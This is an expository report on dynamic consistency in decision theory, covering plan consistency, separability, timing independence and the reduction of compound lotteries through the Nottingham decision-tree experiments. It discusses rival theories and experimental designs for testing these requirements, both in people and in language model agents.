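# Testing language model agents for the separate components of dynamic consistency

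## Plans, decision trees and the parts of dynamic consistency

Dynamic consistency, a topic in decision theory and experimental economics, concerns whether an agent's choices at different points of one decision problem fit together. Lotito, in *Dynamic inconsistency in choice and different models of dynamic choice*, traces the topic to a 1956 paper by the economist Robert Strotz. Strotz's consumer makes the best spending plan for a coming period and then does not follow it, even though everything has turned out as expected. Choices can also be inconsistent in other ways. An agent can let a risk that has already passed affect its next decision, or answer a problem differently when it is presented in stages rather than all at once. A language model agent, meaning a language model that acts over several steps, each conditioned on the preceding text, can show all of these inconsistencies.

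### A tree with one choice in it

A decision tree maps a problem from start to finish. It has choice points, where the agent picks an option, and chance points, where a random event occurs with probabilities the agent knows. Every path through the tree ends in an outcome. Researchers call both kinds of point nodes, and diagrams usually show choice points as squares and chance points as circles.

Cubitt, Ruiz-Martos and Starmer (2010), in *Are Bygones Bygones?*, gave students at the University of Nottingham a very small decision tree. Some subjects had to pick one of eight squares on a screen, knowing that six were losers. Those who picked a losing square got nothing for the task. The rest then chose between £8 for sure and a gamble that paid £14 with probability 0.8 and nothing otherwise. Other subjects made the same choice without picking a square first.

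A subject with squares still to get past has a 2 in 8, or 0.25, chance of reaching the choice. Each option can therefore be described in two ways, from the start or from the choice. The gamble has a 0.8 chance of paying once the subject reaches the choice, and a 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.2 chance from the start.

| Option | At the choice point | From the start |
|---|---|---|
| Sure thing | £8 for certain | £8 with probability 0.25 |
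| Gamble | £14 with probability 0.8 | £14 with probability 0.2 |

A strategy specifies what to do at every choice point the agent might reach. The Nottingham tree allows only two strategies, "if I survive, take the £8" and "if I survive, gamble". The number grows quickly in larger trees. In *Testing Dynamic Consistency and Consequentialism under Ambiguity*, Bleichrodt, Eichberger and colleagues (2020) had subjects choose one of three colours to bet on if a card carried an odd number and one of three if it carried an even number, which makes nine strategies.

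### Expected utility and the common ratio effect

Expected utility theory is the standard theory of choice under risk. Each outcome has a utility, a number that measures how much the agent wants it. The value of an option is the probability-weighted average of its outcomes' utilities, and the agent chooses the option with the highest value. Utility need not be proportional to money, so an agent that dislikes risk can prefer the £8 without violating the theory, even though the gamble pays £11.20 on average.

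The theory does rule out a change of preference between the two columns of the table. We can set the utility of nothing at 0 and that of £14 at 1, and write *v* for the utility of £8. At the choice point the sure thing is worth *v* and the gamble 0.8, so the agent takes the £8 if *v* is above 0.8. From the start the sure thing is worth 0.25*v* and the gamble 0.2, so the agent again prefers the £8 if *v* is above 0.8. The risk of losing at the squares multiplies both values by 0.25, so it cannot change which is larger.

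Many people take the safe option while it is certain but switch to the risky one when both winning probabilities fall by the same factor. Economists call this pattern the common ratio effect, and the French economist Maurice Allais described it in 1953. In a later example by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, which has the same probabilities as the Nottingham tree, people choose $3,000 for sure over an 80% chance of $4,000, yet choose a 20% chance of $4,000 over a 25% chance of $3,000.

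The Nottingham subjects behaved much the same way in a set of hypothetical questions that followed their main task. When they chose between £18 for sure and a 75% chance of £30, 53.9% took the risk. When the experimenters cut both probabilities to a fifth, to 20% and 15%, 88.4% did. In *How common is the common-ratio effect?*, Blavatskyy, Panchenko and Ortmann (2022) reexamined 143 experimental designs and found this effect in 59.4% of them, no effect in 30.1%, and the reverse pattern in 10.5%. The effect appeared more often when the experimenter scaled the probabilities down a long way and presented the options as simple lotteries rather than in stages. Some of it may come from randomness in choice rather than preference. *Robust Testing Of the Allais Paradox By Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations* (2026) explains that such randomness can produce the effect even in an agent that follows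 expected utility.

The textbook way to apply expected utility to trees with several choice points is backward induction, which *Dynamic and Consequential Consistency of Choices Between Paths of Decision Trees* (Busemeyer, Weg and colleagues, 2000) describes step by step. The planner assigns each final outcome its utility and averages the utilities at each chance point. At the last choice point, the planner keeps the best branch and cuts off the others, then moves back one choice point and does the same on the trimmed tree, until reaching the start. With *v* at 0.9, for instance, the sure thing beats the gamble at the Nottingham choice point, so the gamble branch is cut and the whole tree is worth 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.225.

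The procedure depends on two assumptions, both of which an experimenter can check. The first is that the agent, on reaching a choice point, will take the branch that the calculation kept. The second is that the value of a branch depends only on what follows it.

### Three questions about the same tree

Suppose an agent shows the common ratio pattern. It takes the £8 when the choice is offered on its own, but prefers the gamble when asked before the squares appear. It then selects a square, which turns green.

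Plan consistency means doing at a later point what one planned at the start for that point, when nothing unforeseen has happened. Getting the green square is good luck, but the plan was made for exactly that case, so it gives the agent no reason to reconsider. An agent that planned to gamble and now takes the £8 therefore violates plan consistency. If it had learned in the meantime that the gamble paid out only half the time, it could change its mind without being inconsistent. A test needs to record the agent's plan before the squares and its choice after them, and must leave the agent free to depart from the plan.

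Separability means choosing at a decision point as one would if the rest of the problem stood alone. Cubitt and colleagues state it in terms of the decision tree. If the part of the tree that begins at the choice point is cut off and given to the agent as a new problem, the agent should pick the same option as before. In the example, that means comparing subjects who got past the squares with subjects who never saw any. Both groups have the same £8 and face the same gamble. Survivors might feel that they have used up their luck and turn cautious, which would violate separability. A choice that changed with the size of a consolation prize for losers would also violate it, because a survivor can no longer receive that prize.

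An agent satisfies normal-form equivalence if it chooses the same strategy whether it decides stage by stage or all at once. To test this, an experimenter can present the problem both as a decision tree (its extensive form) and as a list of complete strategies (its normal form). In the normal form, the agent makes one binding choice between the two strategies before anything happens, and a computer then carries out the chosen strategy.

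Normal-form equivalence is easy to confuse with plan consistency when the tree has only one choice point, but the two differ in whether the early choice binds. Suppose an agent would like to gamble but foresees that after a green square it will want the £8. It plans to take the £8 and later does, so its plan and action match. If the early choice were binding, it would pick the gamble, because it could not switch to the £8 later. This agent satisfies plan consistency but fails normal-form equivalence. The measurement that Busemeyer and colleagues used falls between the two requirements. They asked people for a planned choice, which a computer carried out, and compared it with the choice the same people made on another trial after reaching the last stage.

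Someone could also offer the right-hand column of the table without a tree, as a choice between two plain lotteries, £8 at 0.25 and £14 at 0.2. Hey and Paradiso (1999), in *Dynamic Choice and Timing-Independence*, call the staged version, the version with an advance plan and the plain version "strategically equivalent", because all three let the agent choose from the same set of probabilities over final outcomes. To treat the advance-plan and plain versions alike, an agent must also treat a two-stage lottery like the single-stage lottery with the same overall probabilities. This separate requirement is called reduction of compound lotteries, and an agent can fail it without being inconsistent over time in any interesting sense.

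The agent with the green square must violate one of two requirements. If it takes the £8, it abandons its plan, and if it gambles, it departs from what it would do if it faced the same choice on its own. Theorists disagree about which requirement should give way. In *Dynamic Choice and the Common Ratio Effect*, Cubitt, Starmer and Sugden (1998) used an experiment with five problems to test which one people violate.

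### One idea under several names

The literature has no agreed vocabulary. Different papers give the same requirement different names or, worse, use the same name for different requirements.

| Requirement | What a test sets side by side | Names in other works |
|---|---|---|
| Plan consistency | The plan before the squares and the free choice after them | Dynamic consistency (Busemeyer and colleagues, Lotito, Bleichrodt and colleagues) |
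| Separability | The choice after the squares and the same choice with no squares | Consequential consistency (Busemeyer and colleagues); consequentialism (Bleichrodt and colleagues); history-independence |
| Normal-form equivalence | The tree played in stages and one binding choice between strategies | Normal-form/extensive-form coincidence (Lotito, after the philosopher Edward McClennen) |

"Dynamic consistency" is the most confusing term, since it can mean the whole subject or only the keeping of plans. *When Allais meets Ulysses* uses it in the narrow sense, alongside consequentialism and reduction of compound lotteries. "Consequentialism" is almost as confusing. In ethics it is a view about what makes acts right. The economist Peter Hammond uses it for a stronger principle, that only consequences should count in valuing acts, and derives much of expected utility theory from it. *Rationality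 and dynamic consistency under risk and uncertainty* avoids some of this confusion by using the terms "dynamic consistency", "separability" and "reduction of sequential choice", the last of which is closely related to normal-form equivalence. Busemeyer and colleagues use "strategic consistency" to mean that the planned choice matches the isolated one, which is unrelated to listing strategies. It holds automatically for anyone who satisfies both plan consistency and separability.

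### When the agent is a language model

A language model continues the text it receives. To turn it into an agent, a developer wraps it in software that calls the model repeatedly. Each call supplies the instructions, a record of earlier steps and any new information from the outside world, such as search results, and the software carries out the model's reply as the next action. One exception is *Bellman Language Models* (2026), which moves recurring decisions out of the model and solves them from estimated probabilities and stated costs. In the other designs that the paper surveys, the model still makes the decisions, even where developers change what it reads, for example by letting it rewrite its own context.

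For a language model agent, having survived a risk is a few lines of text in the context, and so is its plan, unless training has left some trace of the plan. An experimenter can therefore add or delete a past at will, but doing so also changes the wording of the prompt, and wording alone can change the answer. *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (2026) gave seven models the same probabilities, phrased once as gains and once as losses. The models' advice differed substantially more between the two phrasings than between repeated runs of one phrasing, and the effect persisted when conversational language replaced fixed templates. *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* (2026) used paraphrases as a check, because a result from one prompt may not hold for another.

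The order of the options can also affect a model's choice. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) tested whether models treat identical options alike regardless of their position in the list. Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.836 on its measure, and Gemma 4 scored 0.000. Suppose a tester lists the £8 first in the version without squares and second in the version with them. A model with a strong position bias would then seem to violate separability even though the squares had made no difference.

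Evidence that a model's past affects its choices is easy to find but harder to interpret. *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?* (2025) describes models that respond to a loss by making it their new goal to recover the original stake and sharply raising the bet, and others that take bolder risks with winnings than with the money they began with. Separability only concerns cases where the problem ahead is the same, and a gambler who has just lost has less money left to bet, so this behavior does not by itself show a failure of separability.

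*Lessons from Luck* (2026) comes closer to holding everything else fixed. In its experiment, a model wrote a lesson from a run whose outcome was partly chance. A fresh session of the same model, with that lesson in memory, then named the tool it would call first in the next run. The decision, the information behind it and the task stayed the same, so the study could test whether a lesson drawn from luck shifts the next choice more than the bare outcome does. However, a past outcome can be real evidence about how well a tool works. The colour of a square gives no information about the gamble that follows it, which makes the Nottingham tree a cleaner test.

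If an evaluator combined all of this into one consistency score, two agents with the same score might need opposite repairs, because one drops sound plans while the other keeps its plans but lets branches it can no longer reach influence its choices. *Instrumenting Failure* (2026) makes a similar case about games, where a win rate does not show what an agent did at each decision. It scores every decision point on eight separate properties. Answering the three questions separately lets an evaluator tell which comparison failed and look for the cause there.

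## How the requirements fit together, and which may be given up

An agent with common ratio preferences takes the £8 when the choice stands alone, but takes the gamble when both chances of winning are a quarter as large. The table lists five versions of the Nottingham problem, which lead from the first choice to the second in four steps. Each step changes one feature of the problem, and under a requirement of consistency that change should not affect the agent's choice.

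| Problem | What the agent faces | Requirement for choosing alike in this problem and the next |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | £8 for sure or a 0.8 chance of £14, with nothing beforehand | Separability |
| 2 | The same choice, after getting past the squares | Timing independence |
| 3 | The same choice, as a binding commitment before the squares | Frame independence |
| 4 | Two lotteries in stages: a 0.25 chance of £8, or a 0.25 chance of playing the gamble | Reduction of compound lotteries |
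| 5 | Two plain lotteries: £8 with probability 0.25 or £14 with probability 0.2 | |

### Why the four requirements collide

Suppose the agent takes the £8 in Problem 1. Separability requires it to take the £8 in Problem 2 as well, because it has already passed the squares. Timing independence requires it to commit to the £8 in Problem 3, where it makes the same decision earlier. Frame independence requires the same choice in Problem 4, which replaces the tree with two lotteries that have the same stages. Reduction requires the same choice in Problem 5, because a 0.25 chance of a 0.8 chance is a 0.2 chance. The common ratio agent takes the £8 in Problem 1 but gambles in Problem 5, so it violates at least one of the four requirements. So does an agent with the reverse pattern, which gambles in Problem 1 and takes the £8 in Problem 5.

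In a tree with one choice point, timing independence amounts to normal-form equivalence, so it asks for more than plan consistency does.

Problem 5 mixes each option of Problem 1 with the same 0.75 chance of nothing. Under the independence axiom of expected utility theory, mixing two options with the same third option in the same proportion never changes which is better. An agent that meets all four requirements must obey the axiom in this case. *Rational Dynamic Choice and Expected Utility Theory* (Cubitt, 1996) derives the axiom from restrictions on choice in sequential problems, and shows that a different restriction supports the theory's other main principle, that an agent can rank its options consistently.

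The decision theorist Howard Raiffa gave an early version of the argument in 1968, and Lotito retells it. An urn holds 89 orange balls and 11 white ones. An orange ball wins a fixed prize. A white ball lets the agent choose between $1 million for sure and a 10 in 11 chance of $5 million. The agent announces its choice at 8:55, draws a ball at 9:00 and, if the ball is white, makes the actual choice at 9:05.

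If the orange prize is $1 million, announcing the safe option guarantees $1 million, and most people prefer that to taking a 1% risk of getting nothing. If the orange prize is nothing, the choice is between an 11% chance of $1 million and a 10% chance of $5 million, and most people prefer the chance of $5 million. At 9:05, the agent can no longer win the orange prize. An agent with these preferences that ignores the prize at that point makes the same choice in both versions, and so contradicts one of its two announcements.

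These arguments do not settle which requirement should be given up. When Cubitt and colleagues ran the five problems with real money, their subjects violated timing independence, but this does not show whether a rational agent may violate it.

### Keeping every requirement and rejecting the preferences

Hammond (2022), in *Prerationality as Avoiding Predictably Regrettable Consequences*, keeps separability and the other requirements and concludes that the common ratio preferences are irrational. He bases his argument on regret over mistakes the agent could have foreseen, which he distinguishes from regret over bad luck. He borrows an example from the statistician Leonard Savage, who had himself reported preferences of Allais's kind before realizing they violated independence. In it, a man buying a car for $2,134.56 is tempted to add a radio because a total of $2,228.41 hardly seems different.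 Then he reflects that if he already owned the car, he would never pay $93.85 for a radio.

Hammond assumes that for any two prospects, the agent can judge which, if either, it would be a mistake to end up with. He then requires a single rule of behavior for all finite decision trees, including the smaller trees that remain after some moves. The rule must never lead to a result the agent could have predicted it would regret. He proves that such a rule exists only if the agent's judgments form a consistent ranking, obey independence, and satisfy a related principle for events without known probabilities.

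The Nottingham tree shows how an agent with common ratio preferences fails. After a green square, taking the gamble is a mistake because the agent prefers the £8. But at the start it prefers a 0.2 chance of £14 to a 0.25 chance of £8, so planning to take the £8 is also a mistake. The tree allows only these two strategies, and whichever one the agent follows, it has reason to regret it at one of the two points.

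The proof's weak point is the requirement about smaller trees, which says that the agent should judge its position after the green square as if there had been no squares. Someone can reject this and still agree that foreseeable mistakes are worth avoiding. The requirement is separability in other words, so the proof will not persuade anyone who rejects separability.

The issue arises even without probabilities. *Subtree Perfectness, Backward Induction, and Normal-Extensive Form Equivalence* (2011) gives the example of a person who turns down scones in order to choose later between cake and ice cream. The person plans to have ice cream, but might have picked cake if only cake and ice cream had been on offer from the start. The paper extends Hammond's results to agents that have neither probabilities nor utilities, and finds that backward induction can work for some agents that fail the full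 requirement.

### Letting the past count

Machina (1989), in *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty*, gives up separability. His agent has preferences over whole prospects, and the chance of losing at the squares is part of the prospect. Once the agent has borne that risk, it is "gone in the sense of having been consumed", in a phrase that Lotito quotes, but it is still relevant to the choice. At the choice point, the agent should therefore apply its original preferences to the whole prospect, including the losing squares.

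After a green square, Machina's agent compares a 0.25 chance of £8 with a 0.2 chance of £14, as it did at the start. It therefore gambles as planned, though it would take the £8 if it met the same choice without any squares. Cubitt and colleagues call this procedure back-tracking. They point out that, as long as the agent multiplies probabilities correctly, only the overall chance of reaching the choice should matter, not the number of risks along the way. They built a second version of their tree in which subjects had to pick six of the eight squares without hitting the one losing square. The chance of surviving is again 0.25, so a back-tracking agent should choose the same way in both versions.

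It is hard to say how far back such an agent should look. The diagram starts at the squares, but the agent also took risks on its way to the laboratory. If those count, the chances of £8 and £14 shrink further and the choice may change again. Otherwise, the agent's decision depends on where somebody started the diagram. Two people with the same tastes and options could also choose differently because only one of them had faced the squares. Machina can accept this, since the two have borne different risks, but he still needs a reason to start counting risks at one point rather than another.

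McClennen, who also rejects separability, relies on the agent's ability to stick to a decision. In *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990) he distinguishes three things at a choice point: what the original plan prescribes, what the agent now finds acceptable, and what it would choose if the problem had started there. Plan consistency requires what the agent now finds acceptable to match the plan, while separability requires it to match what the agent would choose if the problem had started there. For a common ratio agent, that choice conflicts with the plan.

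McClennen's resolute agent picks the plan that looks best at the start and lets that plan determine its later choices. The argument for resolution is practical, because a resolute agent gets the best prospect in the tree, judged by its preferences at the start, while an agent that decides afresh at every point has to accept a worse one.

An agent may not be able to be resolute just by deciding to be. In an example Hammond gave in 1976, a person would most like to take an addictive drug for a while and then stop. His second choice is never to start, and his last is to become addicted. Once he has started, he will prefer to continue. A resolute agent would start and then stop, which addicts may wish to do but be unable to. According to Lotito, the economists Edi Karni and Zvi Safra dismiss a plan of this type, which the agent knows it will not want to carry out, as "self-deceiving". The objection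 has less force in the Nottingham tree, where the agent has nothing like a craving to overcome in order to take the gamble.

### Planning around one's later choices

Karni and Safra recommend that a decision maker treat its own future behavior as given when it plans. They model the decision maker as a collection of agents, one at each choice point, and look for a set of moves in which each agent's move is best from its own position, given what the later agents will do. They find these moves by working backward from the last choice. This approach keeps separability, and the decision maker always does what it planned because it adopts only plans that it will follow.

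Such an agent gives up timing independence. It takes the £8 in Problem 2, as it expected to, but in Problem 3, where it can commit in advance, it chooses the gamble.

Many economists see describing one person as a series of separate agents as a serious drawback. *Dynamic Choice under Ambiguity* (Siniscalchi, 2010) avoids this by starting from a single agent's initial preferences over whole decision trees. For the Nottingham problem, this means comparing three trees: one that offers survivors both options, one with only the gamble and one with only the £8. An agent that plans around its later choices prefers the gamble-only tree to the tree with both options, and is indifferent between the tree with both options and the £8-only tree. The indifference shows that the agent expects to take the £8 and sees no value in being able to gamble. An observer can learn this from the agent's choices among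 trees, without asking what it believes about itself.

Critics have long complained that such agents turn down free information. Suppose the common ratio agent may decide either before or after it sees the color of its square. By waiting, it could learn without any penalty whether the decision matters at all, yet it insists on deciding first. Siniscalchi replies that waiting also restores an option that the agent would rather not have. Since the agent can't get the information without that option, refusing both makes sense if it wants to limit what it can do.

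One of Siniscalchi's own examples is harder to explain away. His agent draws one of 100 numbered balls. Balls 12 to 100 pay $1 million. With any of the other eleven, the agent chooses between $1 million for sure and a gamble that pays $5 million on ten of the balls and nothing on the remaining one. At the start the agent would rather have the certain million, but it knows that it will gamble if it reaches the choice. It therefore takes an early exit that pays $900,000 in cases where a resolute agent would have followed the safe plan and collected $1 million. The economist Valentino Dardanoni constructed a case in which planning around later choices is worse, judged from every choice point, than not thinking ahead at all.

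### Giving up the reduction of compound lotteries

An agent can work backward through a decision tree in two ways. It can cut off the branches it will not take and then multiply the remaining probabilities, or it can replace each later part of the tree with its certainty equivalent, the sure sum the agent considers just as good. Hey and Lotito (2007), in *Naïve, Resolute or Sophisticated?*, take this distinction from the economist Uzi Segal and fit both versions to their data.

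Suppose the agent values the £14 gamble, on its own, at £7.50. If it replaces the gamble with this certainty equivalent, a 0.25 chance of playing the gamble becomes a 0.25 chance of £7.50, which is worse than a 0.25 chance of £8. The agent therefore takes the £8 in Problems 1 to 4 and the gamble only in Problem 5. It satisfies separability, timing independence and frame independence, and the whole common ratio effect comes from its failure to reduce two-stage lotteries.

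Under this solution, the agent is no longer inconsistent over time, but it now gives the same risk two different values. It turns down a 0.2 chance of £14 when the chance comes in two draws and accepts it when it comes in one. Anyone who can split or merge the draws can therefore change the agent's choice without changing the probability or the prize. One could reply that the agent has a preference about the number of draws itself, but then "£14 with probability 0.2" no longer fully describes what it gets.

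The table shows what a common ratio agent would do in the five problems on each of these views. None of the views gives up frame independence. Hammond has no row because he thinks a rational agent would not have these preferences.

| View | Problem 1 | Problem 2 | Problem 3 | Problem 4 | Problem 5 | Requirement given up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machina, McClennen | £8 | Gamble | Gamble | Gamble | Gamble | Separability |
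| Karni and Safra, Siniscalchi (multiplying probabilities) | £8 | £8 | Gamble | Gamble | Gamble | Timing independence |
| Segal (certainty equivalents) | £8 | £8 | £8 | £8 | Gamble | Reduction |

### An early exit that tells the types apart

An agent that never thinks about its later preferences also fits the middle row. It takes the £8 in Problem 2 because by then it wants the £8, and it commits to the gamble in Problem 3 because it wants the gamble when it commits. The five problems therefore cannot distinguish an agent that plans around its change of preference from one that overlooks it.

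A small addition to the Nottingham tree can do this. Before the squares, the agent may now leave the tree and take a lottery that pays £9 with probability 0.25 and nothing otherwise. If it stays, the tree continues as before. Suppose that at the start it ranks a 0.2 chance of £14 first, a 0.25 chance of £9 second and a 0.25 chance of £8 last. Suppose also that after a green square it prefers the £8 to the gamble.

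A naive agent ignores the coming change. It stays because it wants the gamble, reaches the choice a quarter of the time and then takes the £8. Staying therefore gives it a 0.25 chance of £8. The exit offered the same chance of £9, so it dominates this result, and no attitude to risk could justify turning it down for the £8.

A resolute agent stays and gambles, which gives it the 0.2 chance of £14 that it wanted. A sophisticated agent, which plans around its later choices, sees that it would later take the £8, so it rules out the gamble, compares £9 with £8 at the same odds, and leaves.

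| Type | Before the squares | After a green square | Result seen from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | Stays | Takes the £8 | £8 with probability 0.25 |
| Resolute | Stays | Gambles | £14 with probability 0.2 |
| Sophisticated | Takes the exit | | £9 with probability 0.25 |

Two of these patterns are ambiguous on their own. An expected utility agent that dislikes risk also takes the exit, and one that likes the gamble enough also stays and gambles. An evaluator can call an agent that exits sophisticated, or one that stays and gambles resolute, only after other problems have shown that it has common ratio preferences. No expected utility agent stays and then takes the £8, because one that prefers the £8 to the gamble would do better still by taking the exit.

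### Which type are people?

Hey and Lotito used this idea to classify 50 students at the University of York. Each student worked through 12 decision trees, in three sets of four. In one set, the basic tree gave the student a 0.25 chance of reaching a choice between £30 for sure and a 0.8 chance of £50. Another tree added an early exit, which paid £31 with probability 0.25 and £1 otherwise. The other two trees presented each of these problems as a single choice made at the start.

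The experimenters also wanted to know what the students expected themselves to do. Asking for a plan would not have worked well, because students have no reason to report one honestly unless they must carry it out, and forcing them to carry it out turns the problem into one of commitment. The question might also have prompted students to plan when they otherwise would not have.

Hey and Lotito therefore had the students bid for the right to play each tree. The students sat in groups of five and had 15 minutes to practice and bid on each set. The highest bidder on one randomly drawn tree paid the second-highest bid out of a £20 fee and kept whatever the tree paid. A naive student bases her bid on the prospect that looks best from the start, even if she will not follow through, while a sophisticated student bases hers on the prospect she will end up with.

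This gave 24 observations per student, 12 choices and 12 bids. Hey and Lotito assumed that students weighted probabilities in a way that allows the common ratio effect, with expected utility as a special case, and that students made random errors when valuing lotteries. The researchers fitted the naive, resolute and sophisticated models to each student's data by maximum likelihood, choosing the parameter values that made the data most probable. They classified each student by the model that fit best.

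| Students | Naive | Resolute | Sophisticated |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 50 | 25 | 20 | 5 |
| The 28 who clearly departed from expected utility | 15 | 12 | 1 |

The second row is more informative, because the three types behave identically if they follow expected utility. Individual labels are less certain than the totals, because random error makes the types harder to tell apart. For one student, the naive model had a probability of 0.63 and the sophisticated model 0.31. But the overall results do not depend much on the mathematical form of the preferences. Hey and Lotito checked this and found that only two students might have changed type under a different form.

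Hey and Lotito had expected resolution to be difficult and were surprised by how many students were resolute. They suspect that the 15 minutes of practice gave students time to settle on a strategy and see that it was worth keeping. If so, people who face such a decision tree without practice may be less resolute. Few of the students were sophisticated, which fits poorly with most economic models of people with inconsistent preferences about saving, because those models assume that people foresee their own behavior.

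### Errors and policies

An agent that chooses differently in Problems 1 and 2 violates separability, but this is not necessarily a fault. A resolute agent violates separability on purpose. A language model agent might do the same if its developer wants it to carry out a plan agreed with the user at the start, even where it would choose differently if it faced the same choice with no earlier plan.

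The direction of the difference helps distinguish a policy from an error. Back-tracking and resolution both make a common ratio agent more willing to gamble after the squares, as it preferred at the start. An agent that turns cautious because it feels it has used up its luck becomes less willing. An agent whose choice changes with the number of squares, when the overall chance of survival stays the same, is not back-tracking either. The evaluator should also compare the agent's choice with its earlier plan. If the agent departs both from its plan and from what it would do in a fresh problem, none of the theories above justifies its choice.

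A difference between Problems 2 and 3 is just as ambiguous, since naive and sophisticated agents both show it. The early exit distinguishes them. An agent that repeatedly stays and then takes the £8 fails on every view, because Hammond, Machina, McClennen, Karni and Safra, Siniscalchi and Segal would all have it act differently.

The test must offer the better option in a single move, as the £9 exit does. Siniscalchi's planner also ends up with less than another plan would have paid, but it could have got the extra money only by resisting a gamble it knew it would take. McClennen would call that a failure, while Siniscalchi would call it the best the agent could do.

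## The experiment that tests each requirement separately

An agent that takes the £8 in Problem 1 and the gamble in Problem 5 must switch somewhere in between, and theorists disagree about where. Cubitt and colleagues' 1998 experiment tested where people switch. Each subject faced one of the five problems for real money, and the experimenters compared how often people took the risky option in each. Neighboring problems differ in only one respect, so if that rate changes from one problem to the next, the experimenters know what caused the change.

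An earlier experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, from 1981, lacked the full chain of problems, so it could not test each requirement separately. As Busemeyer and colleagues describe it, one group chose between a sure thing and a gamble with nothing beforehand (Problem 1), a second made the same choice ahead of a preliminary risk (Problem 3), and a third chose between plain lotteries with the same overall probabilities (Problem 5). The first two groups preferred the sure thing and the third preferred the gamble. Nobody faced Problem 4, so the difference between the second and third groups could come from a failure of frame independence or of reduction. Nobody faced Problem 2 either, so the agreement between the first two groups could result from two opposite effects cancelling out.

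### Four gaps that add up to the common ratio effect

Let *r*₁ be the share of people who take the risky option in Problem 1, *r*₂ the share in Problem 2, and so on. Each requirement then corresponds to a different gap between these shares.

| Gap | Difference in risky choices | If the requirement holds |
|---|---|---|
| Separability gap | *r*₂ − *r*₁ | 0 |
| Timing gap | *r*₃ − *r*₂ | 0 |
| Frame gap | *r*₄ − *r*₃ | 0 |
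| Reduction gap | *r*₅ − *r*₄ | 0 |

When we add the four gaps, every middle share appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and drops out:

(*r*₂ − *r*₁) + (*r*₃ − *r*₂) + (*r*₄ − *r*₃) + (*r*₅ − *r*₄) = *r*₅ − *r*₁

The right-hand side is the common ratio effect, the increase in the share of people who gamble when both winning probabilities are reduced. The four gaps add up exactly to this effect. If everyone followed a theory that gives up just one requirement, that requirement's gap would equal the whole effect.

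Cubitt and colleagues found a violation of timing independence, a principle that most existing theories of dynamic choice include. Busemeyer and colleagues give some of the figures. In Problem 1, 38% of 50 subjects took the gamble, and in Problem 3, 57% of 51 did, so the separability and timing gaps add up to 19 percentage points. The difference between Problems 2 and 3 was statistically significant, the difference between Problems 1 and 3 was only marginally significant, and Problems 1 and 2 did not differ significantly. Because a 19-point difference was only marginally significant with groups of about 50, the timing gap was probably at least that wide, unless many more people faced Problem 2. A timing gap that wide would put the separability gap at about zero or slightly below.

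So people were more willing to commit to the gamble in advance than to take it once they reached the choice, which fits naive and sophisticated agents but not resolute ones.

Groups of 50 are small for this purpose. When about half of each group gambles, the standard error of a gap is 10 points, so only gaps of about 20 points or more clearly stand out from chance. A nonsignificant result doesn't rule out a real gap of 10 points. Neighboring gaps also share a group. If the Problem 3 group happens to include five extra subjects who gamble, the timing gap rises by 10 points and the frame gap falls by 10, so one unusual group looks like two violations in opposite directions. Repeating the experiment with new subjects would guard against this.

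### Two gaps can cancel

The sum can be zero when the gaps are not. The numbers below are invented, for an experiment with 100 people in each group.

| Problem | People who gamble (invented) | Gap from the problem before |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | |
| 2 | 40 | 0 (separability) |
| 3 | 60 | +20 (timing) |
| 4 | 60 | 0 (frame) |
| 5 | 40 | −20 (reduction) |

An experimenter who ran only Problems 1 and 5 would see 40 gamblers in each group, and so would find no common ratio effect and no conflict with expected utility theory. But people in this example commit to the gamble in advance much more often than they choose it once they reach it. They also value a risk spread over two draws differently from the same risk in a single draw. These two failures cancel out only in the comparison between Problems 1 and 5.

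Many experiments use only the two ends of the chain. The null results that Blavatskyy and colleagues counted among these experiments are evidence about the independence axiom, but they do not rule out wide gaps inside the chain.

### Why each person made one real choice

Giving every subject all five problems would have been much cheaper. Experimenters who do this usually pay each subject for one task, drawn at random at the end, so that subjects take every task seriously and no one wins more than one prize. Economists call this the random lottery incentive system. In their later test of separability at Nottingham, Cubitt and colleagues explain why this system is unsuitable for testing these requirements.

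The random draw is a chance point that turns the session into one large tree. Suppose a subject answers all five problems with the Nottingham prizes, and each answer has a 1 in 5 chance of counting. Problem 1 is then a choice between a 0.2 chance of £8 and a 0.16 chance of £14, and Problem 5 is a choice between a 0.05 chance of £8 and a 0.04 chance of £14. A subject with common ratio preferences who looks at the session as a whole may well choose the £14 gamble in both problems, because no option offers certainty. The experimenter would then record no common ratio effect, even though she would have taken the £8 if Problem 1 had been the only task.

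The experimenter can treat her answer as a genuine answer to Problem 1 only by assuming that she chooses before the payment draw as she would if there were no draw. This is the same as assuming that people choose alike in Problems 3 and 1, which follows from separability and timing independence together. But the experiment is testing both of those requirements, and the shares of 57% and 38% are evidence against the assumption.

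Paying for every task does not solve the problem. A subject who has just won £14 is richer when she reaches the next task, which may change her attitude to risk. The session is then again one larger decision tree.

When each person does only one task, the decision tree on the page is the whole tree, at least for the money at stake in the experiment. But this design produces very little data. Each person makes at most one choice, and most of those who face a preliminary risk make none because they lose first. In an earlier report on the Nottingham test, Cubitt and colleagues describe one condition in which 162 people took part and 50 got to choose.

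If each person chooses only once, the experiment also shows only the net change in choices between two problems. If ten people would gamble only when committing in advance, and another ten only on arrival, the same share gambles in both problems and the timing gap is zero. Identifying those twenty people requires giving each person both problems.

### Asking the same person many times

Busemeyer and colleagues took this approach in five experiments with students at Purdue and Indiana universities. They collected three kinds of choice between a sure thing and a gamble. An isolated choice has no stages before it. A final choice comes after the student has worked through the earlier stages of a tree. For a planned choice, the student decides at the start of the tree, and the computer carries out the decision if the student reaches the end.

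The three kinds of choice correspond to Problems 1 (isolated), 2 (final) and 3 (planned). The researchers use "dynamic consistency" to mean a match between planned and final choices, which this report calls timing independence. Their "consequential consistency" is separability, and their "strategic consistency" covers both steps at once.

Etchart-Vincent (2002), in *Adequate Moods for non-EU Decision Making in a Sequential Framework*, points out that a person's initial strategy, or plan, exists only in the person's mind. Researchers cannot infer it from later behavior, because they are testing whether that behavior follows the plan. They therefore use a binding advance choice as a stand-in. It is a poor stand-in for a sophisticated agent, whose commitment and plan can differ.

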